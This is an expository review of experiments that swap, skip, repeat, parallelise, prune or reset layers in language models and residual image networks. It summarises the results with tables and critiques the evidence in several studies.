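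The beginning is longer in Qwen3-8B. Westerhoff and colleagues skipped or repeated every block of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 was roughly harmless. Both boundaries also appeared when they compared the token probabilities the model would give at different depths.

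### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used these results and several other measurements to propose that language models work in four stages. The swap and deletion results alone show only that layers near the beginning and end are more sensitive to these changes than those in the middle, so the case for four stages depends mainly on the other measurements.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model is thought to join tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a word or a first name and a surname. Early attention should then be local, and early heads do give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. Attention outputs are also large relative to feed-forward outputs in the first few layers. Local attention doesn't prove that the heads are assembling words, so for that claim the researchers rely on earlier studies, which found neurons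 that respond to particular sequences of tokens.

The second stage, feature engineering, runs to about the middle of the network. Here the model is thought to work out what the text means without yet choosing the next token. Some evidence comes from training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the stream to test how well the stream captures a word's meaning in context. The probe's accuracy rises gradually, peaks around the middle and then declines. More evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final map to the stream at an earlier depth to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the second stage, these early predictions hardly move towards the final one.

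In the third stage, prediction ensembling, Lad and colleagues found more prediction neurons, which raise the probabilities of a set of related tokens, such as those ending in "-ing". They suggest that many neurons contribute to predicting the next token, so losing one layer's contribution seldom changes the result. The neuron counts show that prediction neurons are present, but not that their contributions are redundant. The researchers infer the redundancy from the model's tolerance of layer deletions, which is what the stage is meant to explain.

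The last stage is residual sharpening. Suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers, where feed-forward outputs are also largest. The model's intermediate predictions become more concentrated there too. To test this account, Lad and colleagues ran each layer of a five-layer block twice, in the pattern 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final prediction more concentrated than in the intact model. A more concentrated prediction is more confident but not necessarily more accurate. However, some models also improved on benchmarks when the repeated layers were 80% to 90% of the way through, which further supports the sharpening account.

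The boundaries between stages are approximate, several stages may overlap in one layer, and the measurements are averages that individual tokens may not follow. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* called the stages "universal" in its 2024 version, but the published version (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a hypothesis for interpreting computation at different depths. No experiment has tested the hypothesis's most direct prediction, that moving a layer into another stage does more harm than moving it equally far within its own stage.

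### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

Sun and colleagues went beyond neighbouring pairs. They left the first and last layers of Llama2-7B in place and altered a growing group of layers around the centre. The weights stayed frozen. The model then took five benchmarks: HellaSwag and LAMBADA, ARC (science exam questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). By median score, the six treatments rank as follows, from mildest to most harmful:

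| Rank | Treatment of the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run in parallel and average the outputs, then feed the average back in, for three rounds |
| 2 | Run in a random order (average of ten orders) |
| 3 | Run in reverse order |
| 4 | Run in parallel once and average the outputs |
| 5 | Skip |
| 6 | Replace every layer with a copy of the centre layer |

Copying the centre layer was by far the worst treatment. Scores soon fell to chance, because the repeated updates push the stream outside the range that the other layers can use. The other treatments degraded the model gradually as the altered group grew. Both reordering treatments beat skipping, so running middle layers in the wrong order is better than not running them, for whole groups as well as for single swaps.

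Random order probably beats reversal because it keeps more of the original order. Other factors must matter in some architectures, since the tabular models in *When Does Depth Help?* were slightly more accurate with their layers reversed than shuffled, even though reversal preserved slightly less compression. A measure of how much the layers compress the data fell from 1.94 to 1.05 after shuffling and to 1.01 after reversal.

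Running the layers in parallel does more harm than reversing them, perhaps partly because averaging their outputs leaves each of ten parallel layers only a tenth of its usual update. Feeding the average back in adds a similar amount again, so with M layers it takes about M rounds to restore the full sum. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when they parallelised nearly the whole model.

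"Transformer Layers as Painters" explains the benefit of looping differently, by comparing layers to painters. A painter who specialises in wheels may add nothing until the body of a car is on the canvas. A second round gives a similarly specialised layer the input it was missing. Larger groups would also need more rounds for this reason, so the looping results fit both explanations. Adding the parallel updates at full strength would help to tell them apart.

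The general pattern also holds for some other models. Mistral-7B has a similar design to Llama 2 and behaved much like it. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same percentage of layers in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, performance declined similarly. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order. The number of parameters per layer can't explain this, because Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B both have 32 layers and about seven billion parameters.

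On BERT-Large, a 24-layer encoder, looped parallel execution did best and centre copies did worst, as in Llama 2. But the standard BERT evaluation fine-tunes the model on each task, which lets the layers adapt to their new arrangement, so Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with BERT frozen and only a new output layer trained. With or without fine-tuning, the looped version sometimes beat the intact model. Unlike the Llama scores, which measure how well a rearranged model works immediately, the fine-tuned BERT scores measure how well it can recover.

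### Running layers in parallel at full strength

To make models faster, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, give two neighbouring layers the same input and add both updates to it without halving them. The result differs from running the layers in sequence only because layer 2's update is computed without layer 1's. In the earlier example with updates 0.1x and 0.05x², this method gave 1.15 instead of 1.1605.

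They first applied several treatments to stretches of Llama2-7B:

| Treatment | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Ten layers shuffled, starting at layer 15 | 9.1 |
| Ten layers in parallel, starting at layer 17 | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

A rise from 6.2 to 9.1 means the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 16% to 11%. Running ten layers in parallel did about as much harm as shuffling ten. The two stretches of layers aren't identical, but the result suggests that much of the extra harm from running layers in parallel in Sun and colleagues' experiments came from shrinking the updates.

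Running layers in parallel pairs did much less damage than shuffling them. Pairing let 26 layers run in 13 steps with the same perplexity as shuffling ten, probably because each layer misses the contribution of only one neighbour. Groups of three did worse than pairs, as did deleting layers. Averaging the weights of neighbouring layers was no better than deleting them.

Running two layers in parallel is faster because it reduces communication between processors. Large models often split each layer across several processors, which must combine their partial results after every attention step and every feed-forward step. Pairing two layers cuts these exchanges from four to two. The researchers run both attention steps first, add their results to the stream, and then run both feed-forward steps. Each feed-forward step therefore receives the other layer's attention output too, so the result isn't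 numerically the same as running the two layers independently. The journal version, *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs*, reports 1.19 times the original throughput on Llama2-7B, with an average loss of 1.5% in benchmark accuracy.

The losses grew slowly at first, then sharply after the researchers had shortened the chain by nine steps in the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, seven in Llama2-7B and the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, and five in the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that larger models are more robust. But the thresholds all lie between 18% and 23% of each model's depth, so most of the difference comes from larger models having more layers.

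Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to feed-forward steps alone in *FFN Fusion*. After removing some attention steps from a model, they found that the consecutive feed-forward steps left behind could often run in parallel. Feed-forward steps process each token separately, so with no attention between them, none depends on information newly brought in from elsewhere in the text.

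### Mathematics and reasoning fall fastest

The effects differ widely between tasks, which average scores don't show. Sun and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most treatments, while those on HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. When layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. The researchers suggest that layer order matters more for step-by-step reasoning than for tasks that mainly require a sense of what words mean.

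In one of their examples, the problem asks for the total price of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact Llama2-7B multiplied each price by three, got 49.50, 67.50 and 126, and added them correctly to 243. With a handful of its middle layers run in parallel, the model set up the same three multiplications but got all three wrong, with results of 50.50, 70.50 and 142. It then added these incorrectly, giving 192.50 instead of 263.

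This is only one example, and the benchmark scores don't yet show that order is the cause. Scores on GSM8K and ARC also fell fast when the researchers skipped layers, which keeps the remaining ones in order, so these tasks may be sensitive to any kind of damage. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a long answer and end on exactly the right number. If an intervention gave each token a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 100-token answer would be right only about 37% of the time, while accuracy on a question that needs a single choice would hardly drop. Answer length doesn't explain the fall on ARC, which is multiple choice, so the type of reasoning may matter as well.

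Newer models show the same gap. When Calvo González and colleagues ran five pairs of layers in parallel in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 70% to 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but from 85% to 54% on GSM8K. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 82% to 62% on GSM8K with five parallel pairs, but scored 75% with six. Running another pair in parallel can apparently offset some of the harm from the others, so the damage doesn't simply add up.

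The researchers believe that parallel execution disturbs small, fragile groups of parameters that handle arithmetic, but they did not look for such groups in their models. In a Qwen3-4B with nine pairs of layers running in parallel, fine-tuning only the altered layers on general text for 8,192 steps raised GSM8K from 4% to 49% and MMLU from 44% to 61%, both still below the original model's scores.

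### Repeating a block of layers can help

Running several layers twice can improve a model, even though copies of one layer can ruin it. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, dnhkng describes duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The longer model scored higher on every benchmark of a public ranking of open models and took first place. Duplicating a single layer did nothing, and duplicating too many made the model worse. dnhkng suggests that training forms circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

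The choice of block is less likely to be a fluke because the developer selected it using different tests. According to dnhkng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, these were hard mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The follow-up examines whether the effect was specific to Qwen2-72B.

Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, where repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on their MMLU-Pro questions. However, they had tried every block, and the best of several hundred will look good partly by chance. When Sun and colleagues repeated middle layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, the modified model never outperformed the intact one.

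Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why plain repetition usually fails and propose a gentler form. Suppose a block adds 0.1x to its input. From an input of 1, one pass gives 1.1, and training has fitted the later layers to values near that. A second full pass gives 1.21, which overshoots. The researchers instead take K smaller steps,

next x = x + (1/K) · (g(x) − x),

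where g(x) is the block's output. With K = 2, the example goes to 1.05 and then 1.1025, close to the original 1.1. They share the view of a residual network as an approximation of a continuous process, in which smaller steps reach the same end point more accurately.

In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of two half-size steps depended on how many middle layers the block contained:

| Layers in the block | Change in average accuracy over 16 tasks (percentage points) |
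|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

The collapse in the last row is consistent with the special role of the first and last layers, because repeating the whole stack feeds the last layer's output back into the first. Full-size repetition did worse than damped repetition. Six full passes through the chosen block lowered average accuracy by almost 18 points.

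Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, a more elaborate version of the method raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points in 27 cases and changed it by no more than 0.3 in 12. The largest gain was 2.6 points, for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the settings in advance for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All eight accuracy scores rose, by about half a point on average. Some of these gains were tiny. On SciQ, a 1,000-question science test, the model answered two more questions correctly.

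*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from reapplying a block while keeping the stream close to its normal values. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained layers during training. When the researchers retrained one four-layer block to repeat, layers 8 to 11 and layers 12 to 15 worked best.

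These gains don't contradict the failure of centre-layer copies. A model with a repeated block, such as 1-2-3-4-3-4-5, still runs every original layer. A model filled with centre copies, such as 1-3-3-3-5, loses layers 2 and 4 and runs layer 3 three times. dnhkng found a single extra copy harmless, and the damped repetition of one layer in Qwen3-1.7B brought a small gain, so repetition alone doesn't ruin the model.

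The repeated unit does not always have to contain several layers. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention steps of the initial layers and often saw a significant improvement. This complicates dnhkng's proposal that repetition helps only when it covers a complete circuit of about seven layers. It also shows that the early part of a network, where swaps do the most harm, can tolerate some kinds of repetition.

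### A different layer order for each question

For six models, Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for a sequence of layers that produced the correct answer to each question, allowing blocks of up to four layers to be skipped or repeated. Repeating blocks corrected more wrong answers than skipping them, and combining the two corrected the most. With a small fixed set of sequences, the models answered far more questions correctly than with the normal order.

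But the search finds a working sequence by checking the model's output against the correct answer, which a user doesn't have. Trying many sequences on a multiple-choice question will also sometimes hit the right option by luck. On MMLU-Pro, the successful sequences were indeed tied to the correct answer's position in the list rather than its content. Undoing one skip or repeat also usually made the answer wrong again.

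The researchers then trained a small network to choose a sequence of layers from the question alone. On every model, it ranked the normal order first. An earlier study had reported gains from such a network, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that the gains came from correcting the format of answers, which a single fixed sequence did better. Their search shows that other orders can produce correct answers, but not that anyone can yet predict which order will work for a given question.

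### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models replace each feed-forward step with a mixture of experts, which is a set of alternative feed-forward networks with a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The evidence on these models comes from repeating layers rather than swapping them. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a whole block tends to make these models unstable. On the second pass, the routers receive slightly different input and may select other experts, so the model doesn't repeat the same computation.

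Their remedy is to finish all repetitions of one layer before moving to the next, and to keep that layer's choice of experts fixed. In Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, repeating the whole block lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 2.0 points, while repeating layer by layer raised it by 0.9. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, however, Qwen1.5-MoE gained 1.0 point from whole-block repetition and lost 1.4 from layer-by-layer repetition.

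A swap would also give each router an unfamiliar stream. The damage could then come from running the same experts in a different order or from selecting different experts. To tell these apart, an experimenter could record which experts the routers select in the intact model and force the swapped model to use the same ones.

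## Swapping two layers is not the same test as replacing one

In Llama 2, replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than running them in the wrong order or skipping them. Garcia compared copying and swapping one pair of layers at a time in 13 public language models to see which test better identifies layers that can be removed. Garcia's study has a single author and needs independent replication, especially because some of its numbers conflict with its conclusions.

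### Two distances between a pair of layers

Both tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change, using KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts. Let p be the intact model's probabilities, and p(i←j) those of a model in which a copy of layer j overwrites layer i. The replacement distance is

d_repl(i, j) = max{ E[KL(p ‖ p(i←j))], E[KL(p ‖ p(j←i))] },

where E is the average over prompts. In words, Garcia copies each layer over the other in turn and keeps the worse result. If p(i↔j) stands for the probabilities after the two layers trade places, the interchange distance is

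d_inter(i, j) = E[KL(p ‖ p(i↔j))].

Garcia treats a pair as strongly similar if its distance is below 0.05 and conditionally similar if it is below 0.10.

Taking the larger of the two distances for each pair, one per direction of replacement, makes replacement look more harmful. Across 32 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, the average replacement distance is 1.13 under this rule, but 0.75 with the mean of the two directions and 0.37 with the smaller distance. Garcia calls the rule conservative, although it widens the gap the study sets out to show. Using the mean instead hardly changes the ranking of pairs.

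For two neighbouring layers with small updates, overwriting layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 changes the output by about f₁(x) − f₂(x). This is usually larger than the swap error (about 0.05 against 0.005 in the earlier numerical example). Layers that compute nearly the same function should therefore score low on both distances, but layers that compute different functions can score high on replacement and still score low on interchange.

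Garcia argues that swapping two layers is less harmful than replacing one because both layers still run. But a swap puts weights in two positions they weren't trained for, while a replacement does so in only one. A swap could therefore be more harmful when the layers are several positions apart.

### Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

Swap distance and replacement distance differ greatly in Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart, the smallest replacement distance is 0.171, for layers 15 and 17, so no pair falls below even the looser threshold. The mildest swap, of layers 25 and 26, has a distance of 0.056, but copying one of those layers over the other gives 0.334, about six times as much.

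In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, both distances are very small. The smallest replacement distance is 0.005, for layers 11 and 12, and the smallest interchange distance is 0.001, for layers 25 and 26. Of the 31 neighbouring pairs, 27 have a replacement distance below 0.05. The interchange distance is still smaller than the replacement distance for every pair, averaging 30% of it.

Garcia used 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen and 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama, so comparisons within a model are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The cause of the difference between the models is unknown. Longer training doesn't seem to make layers more alike, since Qwen3-8B trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion.

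### Removing the layers that each distance selects

Garcia used each distance to choose which layers to prune (delete to make the model smaller). A layer's score is its distance to its closest partner, and the layers with the lowest scores are deleted first. After each deletion, Garcia measured perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, without retraining the model.

Two existing methods served as comparisons. ShortGPT scores each layer by its Block Influence, one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and deletes the layers that change the stream's direction least. SLEB deletes layers one at a time and retests the remaining layers on sample text after each deletion. The table gives the rise in perplexity after removing one, three or five layers.

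| Layers chosen by | Qwen: 1 | Qwen: 3 | Qwen: 5 | Llama: 1 | Llama: 3 | Llama: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 46.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% | 24.1% | 489.5% | 764.7% |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | not given | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |

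On Qwen, removing three layers chosen by the replacement test does almost five times as much damage as removing three chosen by the interchange test. On Llama the two tests tie, even though they select different layers (24 to 26 for interchange, 9 to 11 for replacement).

The comparison with random choice weakens the case for interchange. The 10.2% comes from a variant that could choose only among layers 15 to 21 of Qwen. Without that restriction, the interchange rule removed layers 17, 21 and 26 and raised perplexity by 15.3%, little better than the 17.2% for a random set. On Llama, removing three random layers did no more harm than removing three chosen by either distance. The replacement rule's result on Qwen stands out at three layers because it was far worse than chance.

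Even that result may not be due to the replacement distance. The best replacement pair in Qwen is 15 and 17, so under the published rule Garcia should have removed one of those layers first, but removed layer 32 instead. Removing layer 17 degrades the model by only 2.5%, and a later search found that removing layers 15 and 20 together degrades it by 3.7%. Removing either 15 or 17 first would therefore have done little damage, and the large difference after removing one layer would have disappeared. Garcia also started with layer 17 under the interchange rule, which should have started with 25 or 26. The several-fold difference can't be attributed to the two distances until someone reruns the selection.

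The search also shows the limits of scoring layers in pairs. It tried many combinations of layers, starting from those with the best interchange scores, and found five layers in Qwen whose removal raised perplexity by 20.8%, less than half of the 45.4% in the table. Part of this advantage came from searching on the same text used to measure the result. When the search used separate text, the rise was 30.0%. SLEB did about as well with that separate text, at 32.3%.

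### Claims that the data contradict

Interchange was sometimes the larger distance, although Garcia states that it never was in any model or pair tested. Among the small models that Garcia trained from scratch, interchange distances averaged 1.37 times the replacement distances in six-layer models, and 1.24 and 1.26 times in a pair of 16-layer models. In an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the average interchange distance over 66 pairs was 0.005 above the average replacement distance, so interchange must have been larger for at least one pair.

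Garcia also checked whether a low replacement distance predicts that deletion will do little damage, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, the correlation was −0.229. Garcia reads this as support for the prediction, but the minus sign means that pruning tended to do more damage for pairs with lower distances.

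On Qwen3-8B, both correlations have the expected sign, but replacement distance predicted the damage from deletion better than interchange distance did, with a correlation of 0.784 against 0.624. This is hard to reconcile with the pruning table. Replacement distance was also the better predictor for pairs in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.636 against 0.477, although interchange distance was the better way to choose layers to delete there too.

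For Mistral-7B, Garcia did not run a separate selection by replacement and entered the interchange result in both columns, so the matching entries are not a second example of the tie found in Llama.

### How the gap changes during training

The developers of Pythia published checkpoints from throughout its training, which let Garcia measure both distances as two 24-layer models learned. The gap is the replacement distance minus the interchange distance, averaged over neighbouring pairs:

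| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training | Median gap after training | Largest gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.035 | 0.263 | 0.148 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 | 0.403 | 0.067 | 2.36 |

The average gap grew more than sevenfold in the smaller model and almost twelvefold in the larger one, though not steadily. In Pythia-1.4B the median is far below the average, so a few pairs account for much of the growth. The largest gap is at the boundary of the network, and most pairs in the middle have small gaps.

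The difference between the two distances can grow simply because both distances grow, so this growth doesn't show that the two tests increasingly disagree in relative terms. Both distances start small because an untrained model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens whatever its layers do. The ratio of interchange to replacement would be a better measure. In 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, this ratio rose during training from 0.38 to 0.82 with one position encoding and from 0.46 to 0.68 with another, so the relative gap narrowed.

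### Position encoding is not the main cause

The two distances are similar for neighbouring layers in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each token's position at the input. They differ widely in Pythia and Qwen3-8B, which use rotary position encodings in every attention layer. Garcia therefore tested whether rotary encodings cause the gap.

Turning off the rotation in the trained Qwen3-8B changed the model's predictions greatly, with a KL divergence of 2.50, but the gap remained. Across 12 neighbouring pairs, the average ratio of interchange to replacement fell from 0.304 to 0.259, and the gap widened for 10 of them. Garcia reports a sign test with p below 0.01, but 10 out of 12 gives about 0.02, or 0.04 if the test allows for a change in either direction. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the rotation being on while the model runs, though training with rotation could still have shaped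 the weights in a way that produces it.

The models trained from scratch address that possibility. Garcia trained matched pairs that differed only in their position encoding, the largest with 152 million parameters, 16 layers and two billion training tokens. The overall average ratios were almost the same, but a pattern appeared when Garcia grouped the pairs by how far apart the layers were:

| Model | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
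|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, median ratio | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Rotary positions, median ratio | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, mean ratio | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | not given |

Swapping neighbouring layers does much less damage than copying one over the other, with either position encoding. This advantage disappears when the layers are two or three apart, as expected if moving two layers far from their usual positions does more harm than misplacing one. Position encoding may still have a smaller effect, since the rotary model has the lower ratio for neighbouring layers.

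These experiments are good evidence that the gap does not require rotary encoding, but weaker evidence about large models with long training. Garcia describes the two billion tokens as 13 times the minimum suggested by the Chinchilla scaling rule, but they amount to 13 tokens per parameter, and the rule recommends about 20.

### Copying, deleting and averaging layers 4 and 5

In GPT-2-Medium, layers 4 and 5 have the smallest replacement distance of all pairs, 0.036. It would be natural to conclude that either can do the other's work. Garcia's perplexity measurements suggest otherwise:

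| Change to one layer | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | +5.6% | +5.1% |
| Overwritten with a copy of the other | +5.5% | +6.6% |

Putting a copy of layer 5 in position 4 harms the model about as much as deleting layer 4, and putting a copy of layer 4 in position 5 harms it slightly more than deleting layer 5. The replacement distance is small because the model can do without either layer's contribution, not because the other layer supplies it. A replacement test therefore needs a matching deletion for comparison, just as a swap test does.

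A rough version of that comparison is possible for the two larger models. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen raises the average negative log probability of the text by about 0.025, while copying between layers 15 and 17 gives a divergence of 0.171 in the worse direction. Deleting layer 11 of Llama raises the average by about 0.088, while copying between layers 11 and 12 gives a divergence of at most 0.005. The measurements use different texts, so only the large differences are informative. They suggest that a copied layer can be worse than no layer in Qwen but can almost fully replace the original in Llama.

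Averaging the weights of similar layers fails badly. When Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium this way, perplexity rose by 677%, from about 19 to about 149. Deleting layers 5 and 15 raised it by only 11.8%, so using the averaged weights was much worse than leaving layers out.

Garcia takes this to mean that the two layers compute about the same function with different weights, and that a region of poor solutions lies between those two sets of weights. Mismatched numbering, which ruined the average of the two-neuron network and its renumbered copy, could more simply explain at least part of the damage. Garcia did not align the two layers' neurons and attention heads before averaging, so the experiment can't show whether the layers would merge well once aligned.

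### What pruning destroys

Results from depth pruning, which removes whole layers, have encouraged the view that many layers are expendable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that ShortGPT can remove 20% to 30% of a model's layers and keep up to 85% of its accuracy, or over 90% with further training. Garcia cites Gromov and colleagues, who removed up to half the layers of some open models with minimal loss after light fine-tuning.

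The losses behind these averages are uneven. When Garcia removed one layer of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by only 2.5% and accuracy on school science questions fell from 80.2% to 77.0%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%.

Wang and colleagues found a sharper contrast in the same model. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU declined gradually as they removed more layers with ShortGPT. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning, dropped close to zero once they had removed 10% of the layers.

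They also measured how much a model gains from reasoning for longer, with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The detailed results are milder than their introduction, which describes a collapse on AIME24 after removing a single layer. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still improved as it reasoned for longer. With two or three missing, its accuracy fell sharply and extra reasoning no longer helped much. The other model they tested, s1.1-7B, was fragile after losing just one layer. It sometimes found the right approach, then kept repeating the same step or doubt.

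Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions improved the models that had lost two or three layers, but the gap between them and the intact model still grew as the reasoning got longer. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale would work.

Answer length could again explain these losses, so they don't show that pruning removes a particular skill. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by asking simple questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered accuracy over 200 such problems, so the model had lost some ability to calculate even when it didn't have to write a long answer.

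Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in the code it wrote. Single deletions mostly left summaries of news articles unaffected. In Mistral-7B, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, without a matching fall in its scores. The most damaging layers to remove varied between models and tasks, so a layer that looks safe to remove on one benchmark may be essential for another.

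Shrestha and colleagues then removed a quarter of the layers and tried to repair the models by training them on answers written by their intact versions. Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on tests that score a fixed set of options, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer. They also tried a more favourable method, training all the remaining weights on GSM8K, the same kind of problem that they used for testing:

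| Model | Intact | After pruning | After training on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

The recovery was large for Qwen and Llama but incomplete in every model. Recovery was also incomplete with a different approach to pruning. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers, was trained on about 94 billion more tokens after pruning. When Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned it, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half their baseline score. They treat this result as suggestive because Minitron differs from their own pruned models in several ways.

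### Resetting layers to their starting weights

A network may need a layer to be present without needing what that layer learned in training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) distinguished these cases by resetting a trained layer's weights to the random values they had before training and leaving every other layer unchanged. In a second test, they used fresh random values instead. Both tests remove everything the layer has learned but, unlike deletion, keep the layer in place.

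In a plain network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the random values it had before training did serious harm only in the first layer. The two sets of random values are statistically alike, so the difference must come from the rest of the network. The other layers were trained alongside the original values and can probably still use the features they produce, while new values produce unrelated features in an unrelated order.

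In residual networks, by contrast, many blocks tolerated both kinds of random weights, probably because the skip connection carried most of the signal past them. The sensitive blocks were spread through the network, often at the start of a stage, as in the deletion experiments. More blocks were sensitive on ImageNet than on the easier CIFAR-10, particularly in smaller networks, so the number of layers a network can do without depends on the task as well as the architecture.

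Resetting many blocks to their starting values together did much more harm than resetting them one at a time. In the deeper residual networks, blocks that could each be reset alone generally could not all be reset together. Resetting every other block worked better, and with a careful choice, about half of the layers could be reset together.

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks in which all blocks except the first of each stage either kept their random starting weights or were absent. These are the error rates:

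| Network and images | Intact | One trained block reset, on average | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained without these blocks does almost as well as one that has them, but the trained ResNet152 still depends on them as a group because its other blocks learned to work with them. On ImageNet, ResNet152 with these blocks left untrained did better than the network without them, so even random layers can be useful if the rest of the network learns to work with them.

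Zhang and colleagues argue that layers that survive a reset add little to a network's effective complexity, so counting all its parameters overstates how much it has learned. For this reason, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used the reset test in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They compared robot-control agents that had similar-sized networks but different training conditions, to see how much of its network each agent used.

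### Layer sensitivity during pretraining

Most of these tests use a fully trained model. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tested five language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters at five points during training. They deleted one layer at a time, except the first and last, and measured how often this changed the model's most probable next token. They used ordinary text for all five models, and also mathematics and code for three of them.

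The order of the layers from least to most sensitive was fairly stable. The median rank correlation between successive checkpoints was 0.906, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.675. The first checkpoint came about a tenth of the way through the training period studied, so these results don't show how the order first arose.

The size of the effects changed more, mostly in a few layers. Typically, a fifth of the layers accounted for about two-thirds of the total change between the first and last checkpoints. In each of the three models tested on several kinds of text, the changes occurred in nearly the same layers for prose, mathematics and code. Not all models became more fragile. On ordinary text, the average share of top predictions that changed when a layer was deleted rose from 24.3% at the first checkpoint to 26.7% at the last in OLMo-2 1B, but fell from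 14.6% to 13.1% in OLMo-2 7B.

Tao and colleagues warn that measuring the damage from deleting each layer separately doesn't establish which layers can be deleted together. The joint resets in image networks support this, as does Garcia's result on GPT-2-Medium, where the damage from removing three layers together was 22.3%, while the damage from removing each one separately added up to about 17%.

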